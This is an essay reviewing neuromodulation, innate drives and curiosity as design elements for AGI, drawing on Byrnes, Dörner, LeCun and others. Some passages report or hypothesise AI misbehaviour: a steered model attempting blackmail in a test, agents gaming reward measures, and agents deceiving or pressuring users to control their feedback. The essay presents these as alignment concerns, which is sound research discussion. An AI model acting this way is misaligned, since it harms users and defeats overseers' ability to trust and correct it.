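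But the drug did not significantly improve their accuracy at winning money. It improved their accuracy at avoiding losses from 57% to 67%, although the change in inverse temperature there was smaller and less certain. In mice, *Adrenergic Modulation of Cortical Gain and Sensory Processing* found that atomoxetine made responses more variable. Both results could be right if choices are most consistent at a middle level of noradrenaline, because Parkinson's disease reduces noradrenaline and healthy mice already have plenty. Many researchers also distinguish short bursts of noradrenaline, which seem to favour the best-known option, from a high background level, which seems to favour exploration, but Doya's mapping has a single value for both.

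The locus coeruleus is the brain's main source of noradrenaline. A 2026 study, *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, tested another possibility, that noradrenaline controls how much evidence an animal needs before it commits to a choice. That threshold would correspond to the margin at which Monty's modules stop gathering evidence.

The evidence for acetylcholine is somewhat stronger. *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* (2025) found that the acetylcholine response to a cue reflected how relevant the cue had become, and that this relevance affected the learning rate. In *Spatially heterogeneous acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum promote behavioral flexibility* (2025), acetylcholine rose when an expected reward failed to appear, just before mice changed their choice. This rise varied across the striatum.

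Noradrenaline also seems less uniform than it once did. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (2026) found that individual cells in mice have extensive fibres, but that each cell's fibres mostly reach only some brain regions. Cells near the top of the locus coeruleus responded to reward prediction errors, which Doya had assigned to dopamine. Cells near the bottom were more active when mice ignored signs of a possible reward.

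Assigning one chemical to each setting is therefore probably too simple. Brains seem to use several overlapping signals, each reaching many regions but not all. Engineers could copy that arrangement or ignore it, because a learning system needs a discount factor, a learning rate and some randomness regardless of how animals set them.

Doya has moved away from his original mapping for serotonin. He and his colleagues now suggest that it signals how much time and how many resources an animal has. With plenty of both, the animal can learn gradually, explore more, plan further ahead and collect more evidence, so one signal would adjust many settings together.

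### Psi and MicroPsi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had already designed an artificial mind in which a few signals adjust many processes. In his Psi theory, an agent has needs such as energy, water and certainty. It chooses a motive based on the strength of each need and the chance of satisfying it. A few modulators determine how the agent perceives, plans and acts. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi, which he described in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009).

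Arousal prepares the agent to act quickly. The resolution level sets how much detail it checks when it recognises an object or makes a plan. The selection threshold sets how far a competing motive must exceed the current one before it takes over. For example, if the agent is eating with a hunger of 0.60 and its thirst reaches 0.65, it switches to drinking with a threshold of 0.02 but keeps eating with a threshold of 0.10. The threshold prevents dithering, like the persistence signal in the basal ganglia model, but the amount of persistence varies with the situation.

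Dörner linked the modulators to one another. When a need becomes urgent, arousal and the selection threshold rise and the resolution level falls, so the agent acts fast, sticks to its purpose and overlooks details. This suits an animal running from a fire, but not one choosing which mushrooms to eat. A high selection threshold could also make the agent slow to respond to a second danger.

Dörner and Bach model anger as a combination of high arousal, low resolution, a high selection threshold, displeasure and a motive to attack whatever is in the way, with no separate anger module. Psi builds in the needs, the modulators and the links between them, which is considerably more than Simon's interrupt requires. Dörner's group found similarities between the behaviour of Psi agents and that of people playing the same computer games. This is some evidence for Psi as a model of people, but a machine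 might do just as well with its settings arranged differently.

### Barrett's objection

In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people learn concepts such as anger from their culture, and that their brains use these concepts to make sense of bodily sensations in a particular situation. She denies that fear, anger and the other familiar emotions are innate circuits, arguing that researchers have not found a consistent facial expression, bodily change or pattern of brain activity for any of them.

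*Emotion*, a chapter of *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, defines emotion as the activity of midbrain and brainstem systems that evolution has shaped to guide behaviour. It says that most emotional states involve neuromodulators that broadcast important changes in the body's state to the entire brain. It also accepts the psychologist Paul Ekman's claim that people in all cultures recognise facial expressions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

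Premise 4 doesn't require engineers to install one circuit for each emotion word, which would be a mistake if Barrett is right. Barrett accepts that people are born with a general sense of feeling pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or agitated, and those two dimensions are much closer to global signals than anger is. Byrnes agrees with her about emotion words. He proposes that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many innate "reactions", each with its own effects on the body, and that people learn to group them. A spider and a cliff edge may set off quite different reactions, both of which people call fear.

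Barrett's argument is stronger against innate triggers. Students' hearts race before an exam, and humans can't have evolved an exam detector. Simon's theory allows for this, since a learned stimulus can set off an innate interrupt. A machine could likewise have built-in signals and learn most of the situations in which to use them.

### Letting the system tune itself

Another objection is that a learning system can find good settings by itself. In 2018, Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver showed how in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent updates its network using the current discount, then tests the updated network on new experience. It calculates how a slightly different discount would have changed the result and adjusts the discount accordingly. Agents using this method did better on a large set of Atari games than agents with fixed settings.

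Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, point out that such methods often add new settings, make strong assumptions about training, or rely on noisy estimates. The researchers also had to supply the standard of success, including a discount, for testing the updated network. Gradual adjustment is also too slow for emergencies, since a robot that has just detected smoke can't wait for thousands of updates.

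A self-tuning agent still has a global signal, because one discount affects everything it learns. Self-tuning only changes who or what sets that discount. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, using meta-gradients to find the learning rule itself from the experience of many agents. The rule outperformed hand-designed ones on the Atari benchmark, and it is built into any new agent that starts with it.

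Jane Wang and colleagues (2018), whose work the OIST chapter describes, provide a better counterexample. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on many versions of a task in which the chances of reward varied. After enough training, the network could adapt to a new version even with its weights fixed, because its internal activity tracked which actions were being rewarded. It needed no external signal to change its learning rate. But it was a single network trained as a whole on similar tasks, so any part of it could learn to use information from the others. Separate modules that receive different inputs don't automatically have access to each other's information.

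Lee and colleagues tried to build a faster signal directly. Their agent chooses among several options whose payouts change without warning. An ensemble of learners estimates the value of each option, and the agent measures two kinds of uncertainty. A, the expected kind, is how much the payouts normally vary. E, the unexpected kind, is how much the learners disagree. The agent then sets

α = E / (E + A) and β = 1 / (average E across the options)

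Suppose A is 0.45 for every option. In a familiar situation, E might be 0.05, which gives a learning rate of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 20. If the payouts change and E rises to 1, the learning rate rises to 0.69 and the inverse temperature falls to 1. With the two values used earlier, the agent then picks the apparently better option 55% of the time instead of 98%, and it learns faster from whatever it tries.

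No learner in the ensemble could calculate E by itself, because E is the disagreement among them. This makes the agent a small working example of premise 4. Lee and colleagues report that the method was effective, although the results varied a lot and the task was very simple. They left serotonin out because they found too little agreement about what controls it.

### Emotion-like signals in language models

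Large language models provide evidence that some such signals can arise without anyone building them in. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattering the user. Adding one of these patterns to a model's activity while it was writing made the model show more of that trait.

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) found internal patterns for many emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that changing them affected what the model did. Strengthening the pattern for desperation, for example, made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The patterns mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, so they resemble a rapidly updated estimate more than a lasting mood. The model presumably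 learned them from human writing, so a robot that learned only from its own experience might not develop anything similar.

The company's researchers said that these functional emotions did not imply that the model felt anything. The same caution applies to global signals generally. Simon also set feelings aside, assuming that they came from the body's arousal after the interrupt. Changing β from 20 to 1 makes an agent's choices more random, but there is no reason to think it makes the agent anxious. Some philosophers hold that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, so a signal with all the causes and effects of fear would be fear. A single broadcast number reproduces only a small part of human fear, which affects memory, attention, the body and much else. Engineers can accept premise 4 without deciding whether such signals involve feelings, because the premise concerns only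 what the signals do.

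## Innate drives and how they attach to learned concepts

The temporal-difference error measures whether things went better or worse than a learner expected, but "better" depends on the reward, r, which learning doesn't supply. In the coffee example, a delivery earned 1 and a spill earned −1. If an engineer swapped the two values, the same robot would learn just as efficiently to spill the coffee. Premise 5 is that a system's goals develop from rewards and penalties like these, and that innate drives have to supply them.

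A module that predicts a ball will bounce can learn from its mistakes, because it receives evidence of what happened a moment later. Byrnes points out that nothing in an animal's surroundings provides a similar correction for how it divides its time between looking for food and looking for a mate. How well that division works depends on how many descendants the animal leaves, and that result comes generations too late for the animal to learn from. The hypothalamus and brainstem therefore turn evolved, rough estimates of the right balance into rewards.

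Accurate prediction doesn't determine what to do. If a module predicts that its body will turn left and it does, the prediction is correct, but predicting a right turn and then turning right would have been just as correct.

Monty's modules learn from errors by updating their models of the world, but they have no drive to avoid errors. Such a drive would change what the system does. A system that acted to keep its predictions accurate would do best in a dark, empty room, where nothing would surprise it. People sometimes dislike being confused, but few choose to live that way.

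When a language model writes a plan, the goal comes from the prompt and from the people who wrote its training text, and those people had drives. So a model that has learned only to predict text is not a clear counterexample, even though it can write a sensible plan for a dinner party. Goals that come from people may be enough for an assistant, but premise 5 is more convincing for a system that must act where it has nobody to imitate.

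### What a drive rewards

A drive can be a small piece of circuitry. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised March 2025), Byrnes describes a group of cells in the hypothalamus that respond when an animal is undernourished. They produce the sensation of hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

Evolution couldn't just reward survival and reproduction. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes gives "Don't die" as an example of an aim that makes a poor reward signal, since an animal that dies can't learn from it. An Asterisk magazine article about his theory describes the alternative as a set of intermediate rewards for things such as warmth, food, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species, so a squirrel may get one for burying nuts and a person for gaining status, even if their cortexes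 learn in much the same way.

### Curiosity

A reward for eating or winning doesn't help a learner that has never done either. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, became the standard demonstration of this problem. The player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points, which a program pressing buttons at random almost never does. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned many other Atari games well, scored zero on this one in 2015.

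Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI made much more progress in 2018 by adding a reward for novelty. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. One of them, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The other, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers. The agent's bonus for reaching a screen is the squared difference between the two lists:

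r(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose f turns the picture of an unfamiliar room into (0.8, −0.3) and f̂ produces (0.2, 0.5). The bonus is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.0. After f̂ has trained on many pictures of the room, it might produce (0.7, −0.2), and the bonus falls to 0.02. The agent can then get a larger bonus by finding a room it hasn't visited.

With this bonus added to the game's own points, the agent averaged 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for the average human. The bonus didn't work in every game where points are rare, since the agent scored −3 on Pitfall! In Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept playing around dangerous objects such as the skulls, probably because surviving close to them was rare and therefore still novel.

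Montezuma's Revenge is no longer a serious obstacle. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore, which records the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, and it used random network distillation as one of its two measures of novelty. Go-Explore doesn't need a novelty bonus, but it still has an innate preference for novelty, in the form of a rule its designers wrote to favour situations it has seldom visited.

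Novelty is hard to define. A simpler kind of curiosity rewards an agent for failing to predict what it will observe next. In another 2018 study, Burda, Deepak Pathak and colleagues put such an agent in a simulated maze with a television and gave it an action that switched the television to a random channel. Its exploration of the maze slowed drastically, because it could never predict which channel would come next.

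Suppose, for example, that the prediction error for a stretch of corridor is 1.0 on the first visit and halves with each visit, while the error for the television is always 0.4. By the third visit the agent earns only 0.25 from the corridor, so from then on it earns more by changing channels. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. The agent would then earn 0.5 from the corridor after the second visit and 0.25 after the third, and nothing from the television. But it would have to estimate its own rate of improvement, which is slow and unreliable in a complicated world.

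Random network distillation avoids part of the problem, because f always produces the same output for the same image and f̂ can eventually learn the outputs for a fixed set of channels. A screen that never repeated an image could still attract the agent.

Byrnes assumes that future AGIs will need an innate curiosity drive, but mainly at the start, before they have learned that new information is useful. An AGI that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information as a means to that end, because it has learned that information helps with inventing things. At that point, engineers could probably switch off the innate drive.

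When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex, without the hypothalamus or brainstem, Byrnes replied that activity in the cortex certainly feeds into the calculation of reward. Some circuit still has to determine which activity counts and by how much, and he thought it somewhat arbitrary which region that circuit belongs to. For engineers, it matters more that the circuit isn't learned.

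Language models became knowledgeable without any such bonus during their main training. People had already explored and written down what they found, and developers' choice of which text to include partly takes the place of a curiosity drive.

### Attention to people and speech

Curiosity alone gives a learner no reason to study anything useful. Byrnes imagines an AGI that runs Rule 110 internally forever. Rule 110 is a simple procedure for updating a row of black and white cells, and it produces endlessly complicated patterns. Another AGI might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. McCarthy's robot had the same problem when choosing between saw marks and lunch.

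Byrnes therefore expects an AGI to need an innate pull towards certain things, such as human activity and language, at least early in training. In people, he attributes this pull to the brainstem, citing newborns' attention to face-like patterns and to speech. He says he isn't sure the pull is necessary. One reason for doubt is his earlier remark that, as far as he knew, deafblind people have the usual social emotions. If so, neither a bias towards faces nor one towards voices can be essential for developing those emotions, though touch or smell might play a similar role.

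A small bias can lead to a lot of learning. The Asterisk article describes a model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012. It starts with no concept of a hand or of looking, but it can detect events in which one object makes another move. Whatever causes the movement is usually a hand, so the system learns to recognise hands from these events. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so a system that can also find faces can then learn where a person is looking. It can then learn to attend to the same things as its caretaker, which helps with imitation.

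Training data and surroundings can also direct a machine's attention to people. A developer who trains a network on conversations and videos of people has already made that choice for it, and a robot in a bare laboratory may have little besides people to observe. An innate attention drive matters more when a machine chooses its own experience in a cluttered environment like the real world.

### The grounding problem

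In his essay on social instincts, Byrnes gives the example of feeling hurt when an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. He believes that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, with its circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But those regions lack the concepts of Rita, politics and implication, which are learned and found only in the cortex.

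The genome can't connect the relevant cortical cells to the innate circuit, just as it can't connect a mouse's "bird" cells to its escape circuit. To learn the connection, the brain's learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it was right, and it is unclear where that signal comes from if no innate circuit can recognise an insult.

Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, borrowing a term that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used for the question of how symbols connect to things in the world. He admits that one could respond by concluding that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. An evolutionary psychologist could say that the cortex contains an innate concept of status, located where other innate circuits can access it. Byrnes's hypothesis therefore depends on his account of how a drive can attach to a learned concept.

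### How a thought of cake comes to predict sweetness

Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he once enjoyed and has wanted again ever since. Before his first bite, his cortex had concepts of cake and of eating, because it had spent years learning to predict his sensations. When he took the bite, signals from his tongue went to the cortex and to the brainstem, where innate circuits responded to the taste with saliva, hormones and a reward.

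A separate group of learners connects innate drives to learned concepts. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors and places them mainly in the striatum and nearby regions. Each one receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict one innate signal. There might be one for sweetness, one for goosebumps, one for the stress hormone cortisol and one for valence, his term for how good or bad a thought seems overall. If cake tastes sweeter than predicted, the brainstem sends an error signal to the sweetness predictor, which strengthens its connections from whichever cortical cells were active just before. The cells that represent cake are among them, so they don't need to be labeled.

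The brainstem usually can't supply the right answer, since most of the time there is nothing in the mouth to taste, so this isn't ordinary supervised learning. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (last revised July 2024), Byrnes proposes that each innate circuit acts on the prediction by default and overrides it only when there is independent evidence. For digestive enzymes, the circuit might trigger more production if there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, and stop production if it has gone on for a long time and no food has arrived.

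In a simplified version, the prediction is p = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if concept i is active and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the strength of that concept's connection. After each experience, every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η(T − p)cᵢ

where η is the learning rate. During an override, T is the value from the innate circuit. The rest of the time, T is just p, so the error is zero and nothing changes.

Suppose η is 0.5 and a child alternates between eating cake from a plate and sitting in front of an empty plate. Each time the plate is empty, the child sits there until the innate circuit overrides the prediction with 0.

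| Experience | Active concepts | T | p | Cake weight afterwards | Plate weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cake, plate | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Plate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Cake, plate | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Plate | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Cake, plate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | Plate | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

By the end, a thought of cake alone produces a prediction of 0.72, and a thought of a plate produces only 0.14. Idle thoughts of cake don't weaken the connection, because without an override there is no error to learn from. An innate response to a taste is now attached to a concept that evolution could not have built in.

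The valence predictor then gives the thought of cake some motivating power. Byrnes describes someone who feels cold and goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The innate reward for warmth doesn't arrive until the sweater is on, but the idea of putting it on and the prediction that this will be good both stay active all the way up the stairs. The learner can attach value to the idea in one step, without passing that value back through each moment of the climb.

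A reader raised a good objection to an earlier version of this account. Vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine does, so the account didn't explain why anyone would get up to buy the ingredients. Byrnes answered that the cortex must contain some signal that distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the valence predictor learns early in life that plans lead to rewards more often than fantasies do. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage so that it no longer depends on what that signal is. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't identify the signal, so an important part of planning remains unexplained.

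Byrnes's account also fits a story from the psychotherapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy cured his fear of heights by standing on top of a tall ladder until the terror suddenly went away. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and that this retrained the predictors. He admits that this feels like speculation piled on speculation.

The biological evidence is suggestive at best. The Asterisk article reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, as one would expect if the brain trains many predictors separately. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that evolution put its specific instructions there, though cells can vary for many other reasons. The article is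 sympathetic to Byrnes but describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

### Drives without a taste bud

Sweetness is an easy case because the tongue detects it. Byrnes uses imprinting to show how a drive can attach to something more complicated. A gosling follows whatever conspicuous object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, using the gosling's detailed view of the object as input. After that, the error signal stays at zero. The gosling then has a predictor for one particular goose, which innate circuits can use to reward the gosling for staying close to her. Byrnes says he hasn't read the literature deeply enough to know whether this is right.

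Young songbirds seem to have an innate drive to match a song they have learned. They memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. According to the Asterisk article, their dopamine cells respond to whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate.

Byrnes has since sketched how human social instincts could work along these lines. In his proposal, the brainstem can also trigger involuntary attention to something and change how fast the predictors learn. If it does both when a face appears, for example, the predictors will learn from that moment and learn little from the wallpaper.

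### Why "human flourishing" is harder

All of these drives start with a detector that is crude but right often enough. A short program can detect whether a robot's battery is charging, but nobody knows how to write one that detects whether people's lives are going well.

Byrnes has suggested what he calls a lousy way to attach a drive to a learned concept. An AGI would watch many videos while people marked the moments that showed human flourishing. Those labels would train a predictor, which would then supply the reward. He thinks this could make an AGI want something that matches its concept of human flourishing. But a learned concept is a loose bundle of associations, and he worries that a very capable system would look for whatever matched the bundle best. It might stop human society from ever changing, because any change would make the match worse, or even replace people with a simulation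 of happy ones.

Videos also show other people's behaviour, whereas many of the goals engineers would want concern the AGI's own behaviour. Suppose the labels teach an AGI that it is bad when Alice deceives Bob. Engineers would want the AGI to dislike being deceptive itself, but it might dislike deception by anybody and try to control everyone who lies. Engineers could label the AGI's own actions, but they can only mark the lies they catch, so the AGI might learn to avoid getting caught.

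Byrnes is more hopeful about detecting when a concept has stopped working properly. For example, if predictors that normally agree begin to diverge, the system could treat its plan as a bad one and do nothing. But an AGI that was always unsure would be useless, and he expects developers to reduce its caution until it got things done. He says he holds these views lightly. Still, this is the most difficult part of premise 5, because a drive that is easy to build may be nothing like the goal its designers had in mind.

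### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Yann LeCun proposed a similar division of labour in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of possible actions. It chooses the actions that lead to the lowest cost, where the cost of a state s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate discomfort. It is hard-wired, and learning can't change it. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost from remembered states and the intrinsic cost that followed them. A robot with a low battery might have a small intrinsic cost now but a large predicted one, so it would head for the charger. The critic does much the same job as Byrnes's valence predictor.

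The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate costs, IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢICᵢ(s), and LeCun's examples include drives to keep a full energy supply, explore new situations and interact with people. A component called the configurator can change the weights uᵢ to suit the task. This makes the system flexible but weakens the protection that a fixed module offers. If the configurator learns, it could set the weight for avoiding injury to people close to zero without changing the underlying cost ICᵢ.

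The grounding problem reappears in LeCun's design, where the cost module receives s, a description of the world that other modules have learned to produce. A fixed circuit can easily read a battery gauge, but LeCun also suggests a drive to feel good on perceiving joy in nearby humans, which would require either a detector for joy or some way to find joy in the learned description. He leaves the details open. Byrnes published a reply arguing that the proposal has an unsolved alignment problem, meaning that nobody knows how to make the resulting system want what its designers intend.

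Later systems from LeCun's group at Meta have included the predictive part of the design but not the drives. V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video, and a version trained further on 62 hours of robot recordings could control a robot arm. Given a picture of the desired result, it chose movements that would bring its predicted view closest to the picture. Its objective is simply the distance to a goal that a person sets for each task, so V-JEPA 2 doesn't test whether a fixed set of drives would produce sensible goals over a long period.

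### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience rather than from human text. They want rewards to be grounded, which means based on measurable effects in the world. An agent could learn from profits, exam results, energy use or carbon dioxide levels instead of from a person's guess about whether its plan will work.

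With this approach, designers don't need to find anything inside the learned model. A heart-rate monitor works the same way whatever concepts the agent has formed, much as a tongue detects sugar whatever the cortex has learned about cake. The agent then learns which of its concepts predict the reward. The drawback is that designers can reward only what they can measure.

Silver and Sutton propose a separate neural network that combines many measurements into one reward, because no single measurement captures what a user wants. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user's feedback would adjust the combination, so that a badly chosen reward could be corrected before it did much harm. Part of the reward function would therefore be learned rather than built in, under the control of human approval.

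In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes accepts much of that paper's forecast. He agrees that powerful future systems may have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned games by planning with its own model of them, than with language models. He strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people. An agent rewarded for a higher step count can raise it by attaching the counter to a dog. User feedback would stop that, but once feedback affects the reward, the agent has a reason to control the feedback. A sufficiently capable agent could score higher by pressuring or deceiving the user.

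One response to Byrnes is that an agent will form its values while it is still too weak to coerce anyone. Honest work would then be its only way to earn approval, so it might come to value honest work. Something like this may be true of children. But the argument depends on those values lasting after the agent becomes more capable. Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning throughout its working life, as people do, so its values could keep changing too. Engineers could freeze the part that assigns value, as the gosling's brain seems to do after 16 hours. But then, as with a flame classifier attached to a network that keeps learning, the frozen part might end up responding to something other than honest work.

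## Whether innate structure has to be designed by hand

Premise 6 is that people have to engineer an AGI's innate parts by hand, because training and automated search won't produce them reliably. Evolution produced the brain's steering rules without an engineer and from surprisingly little information, although the Asterisk article on Byrnes's theory describes them as "hand-coded" by evolution.

### How much a genome can hold

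The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to store, so the genome contains about 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc.

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by about 10¹⁴ synapses. Encoding one synapse in the genome would require identifying the neuron at its far end, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. Encoding all of them would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly high on these figures. Even at one bit per synapse, the list would be about 16,000 times too long.

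The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify all the connections among its neurons. A complete table of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold 200 million.

Zador concludes that in larger brains the genome encodes rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. He also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game, which is short too but leaves nearly everything to learning. So the calculation rules out a genome that lists every connection in a larger brain, but it doesn't settle whether the rules produce a brain that already knows things or one that is good at learning them.

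Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Byrnes could accept all of these examples by placing the relevant circuits outside the cortex. The two disagree more directly about faces, because Zador suggests that the cortex itself has innate circuitry for processing them.

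### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador's laboratory later tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works before it has any experience. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small network as the "genome" of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the large network's weights.

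The researchers wanted to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀(G) is the error of the large network before any training, H(G) is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, they fixed the size and reduced the error. For handwritten digits, they trained the large network on 10,000 images, trained the small network to approximate the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's new starting weights. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

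| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random weights would score about 10% on either task. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task lowered accuracy to that level, so the small network had captured the weights' arrangement as well as their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start.

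These innate skills were often specialised. Starting with the digit genome slightly slowed a network that was learning to recognise clothing. The photograph genome helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, using 92 times fewer values. On their original task, the compressed networks started at a higher level but learned no faster, improving along the same curve as the others.

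The results weaken Byrnes's argument that the genome is too small to specify the cerebellum's fine wiring. Here 1,973 numbers were enough to set 636,010 parameters well enough for the network to recognize digits without training. A small genome therefore doesn't prevent a large network from starting out with useful knowledge. The brain would need far greater compression than any of these experiments achieved, and evolution may never have produced such rules for the cortex, but Byrnes needs evidence other than the genome's size to show that it didn't.

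The experiments are weaker evidence about evolution itself. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Natural selection works without this calculation, and what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes. This isn't a drawback for engineers, who can use gradient descent, but they would still have to choose the task, the measure of error and the layout of the network, as these researchers did.

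One experiment relevant to drives rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly. Networks that started with random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or glide along on their backs, which brought about as much reward as running. Networks whose starting weights came from a genome with 4.9-fold compression ran normally from the first episode, and they adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by half. Shuvaev and colleagues think the small genome discouraged tricks that worked only in one setting. But the desired behaviour was apparently also easy to compress in this case, and a small genome might have favoured the tricks if they had been simpler than running.

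### Where the brain keeps its special-purpose parts

Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort its cells into thousands of types by which genes are active in them, give some idea of how many special-purpose parts evolution has built. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex, where one neuroscientist had expected up to 1,000 types. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in somewhat different proportions, whereas most of the small cell clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own types.

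Chen and Macosko compared the number of cell types in each brain region, T, with its number of neurons, N. They describe the relationship as a power law, T = cNᵏ, with k below 1 for the regions that learn and above 1 for those that steer. For example, a region with 100 times as many neurons as another would have 10 times as many cell types if k were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if k were 1.2.

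They propose that learning regions grow by repeating modules, while steering regions grow by adding bespoke cell types, because each innate behaviour needs its own inputs, outputs and timing. Swallowing, for example, uses dozens of muscles in a precise order and has to fit around breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. A circuit for swallowing would be little use for regulating temperature, so evolution can't add temperature regulation just by copying that circuit.

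Chen and Macosko posted this review as a preprint in February 2026, before any peer review. The atlases support the finding about where cell types are concentrated, but the explanation is more tentative, because comparing regions of an adult mouse brain doesn't show how those regions grew over evolutionary time. The paper also isn't independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem concept and thank him for help during the writing.

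If they are right, evolution has built a great many special-purpose circuits. An engineer wouldn't have to copy most of them, because a robot doesn't need to swallow or regulate a heartbeat. The order in which evolution added them may be more useful. In an essay he calls mostly pure speculation, Beren Millidge suggests that early brains could hardwire responses to touch and chemicals because those signals were simple. In his account, eyes produced far more complicated signals, so evolution added new modules and connected them to the old reflexes. The animal had to remain functional at every stage. Hardwiring a response is also easy for an engineer when a single sensor can detect the cue, but an engineer can redesign the whole machine at once.

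### Evolutionary search

Engineers can imitate evolution to give a machine innate structure that they haven't designed by hand. A program creates many candidate networks, tests them, and makes altered copies of the best ones. In 2019 Adam Gaier and David Ha used this approach to find networks that could perform tasks mainly because of their wiring. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tested the network with several values of that weight, and favoured wiring that scored well across those values and had few connections. Some of the resulting networks could control a simulated walker or racing car without any training of individual weights. A network that classified handwritten digits reached about 92% accuracy with the best shared weight.

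This showed that a search can build skills into the wiring alone, but ordinary trained networks were already more accurate on digits. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) says that researchers had not yet managed to use evolution to discover powerful network architectures systematically.

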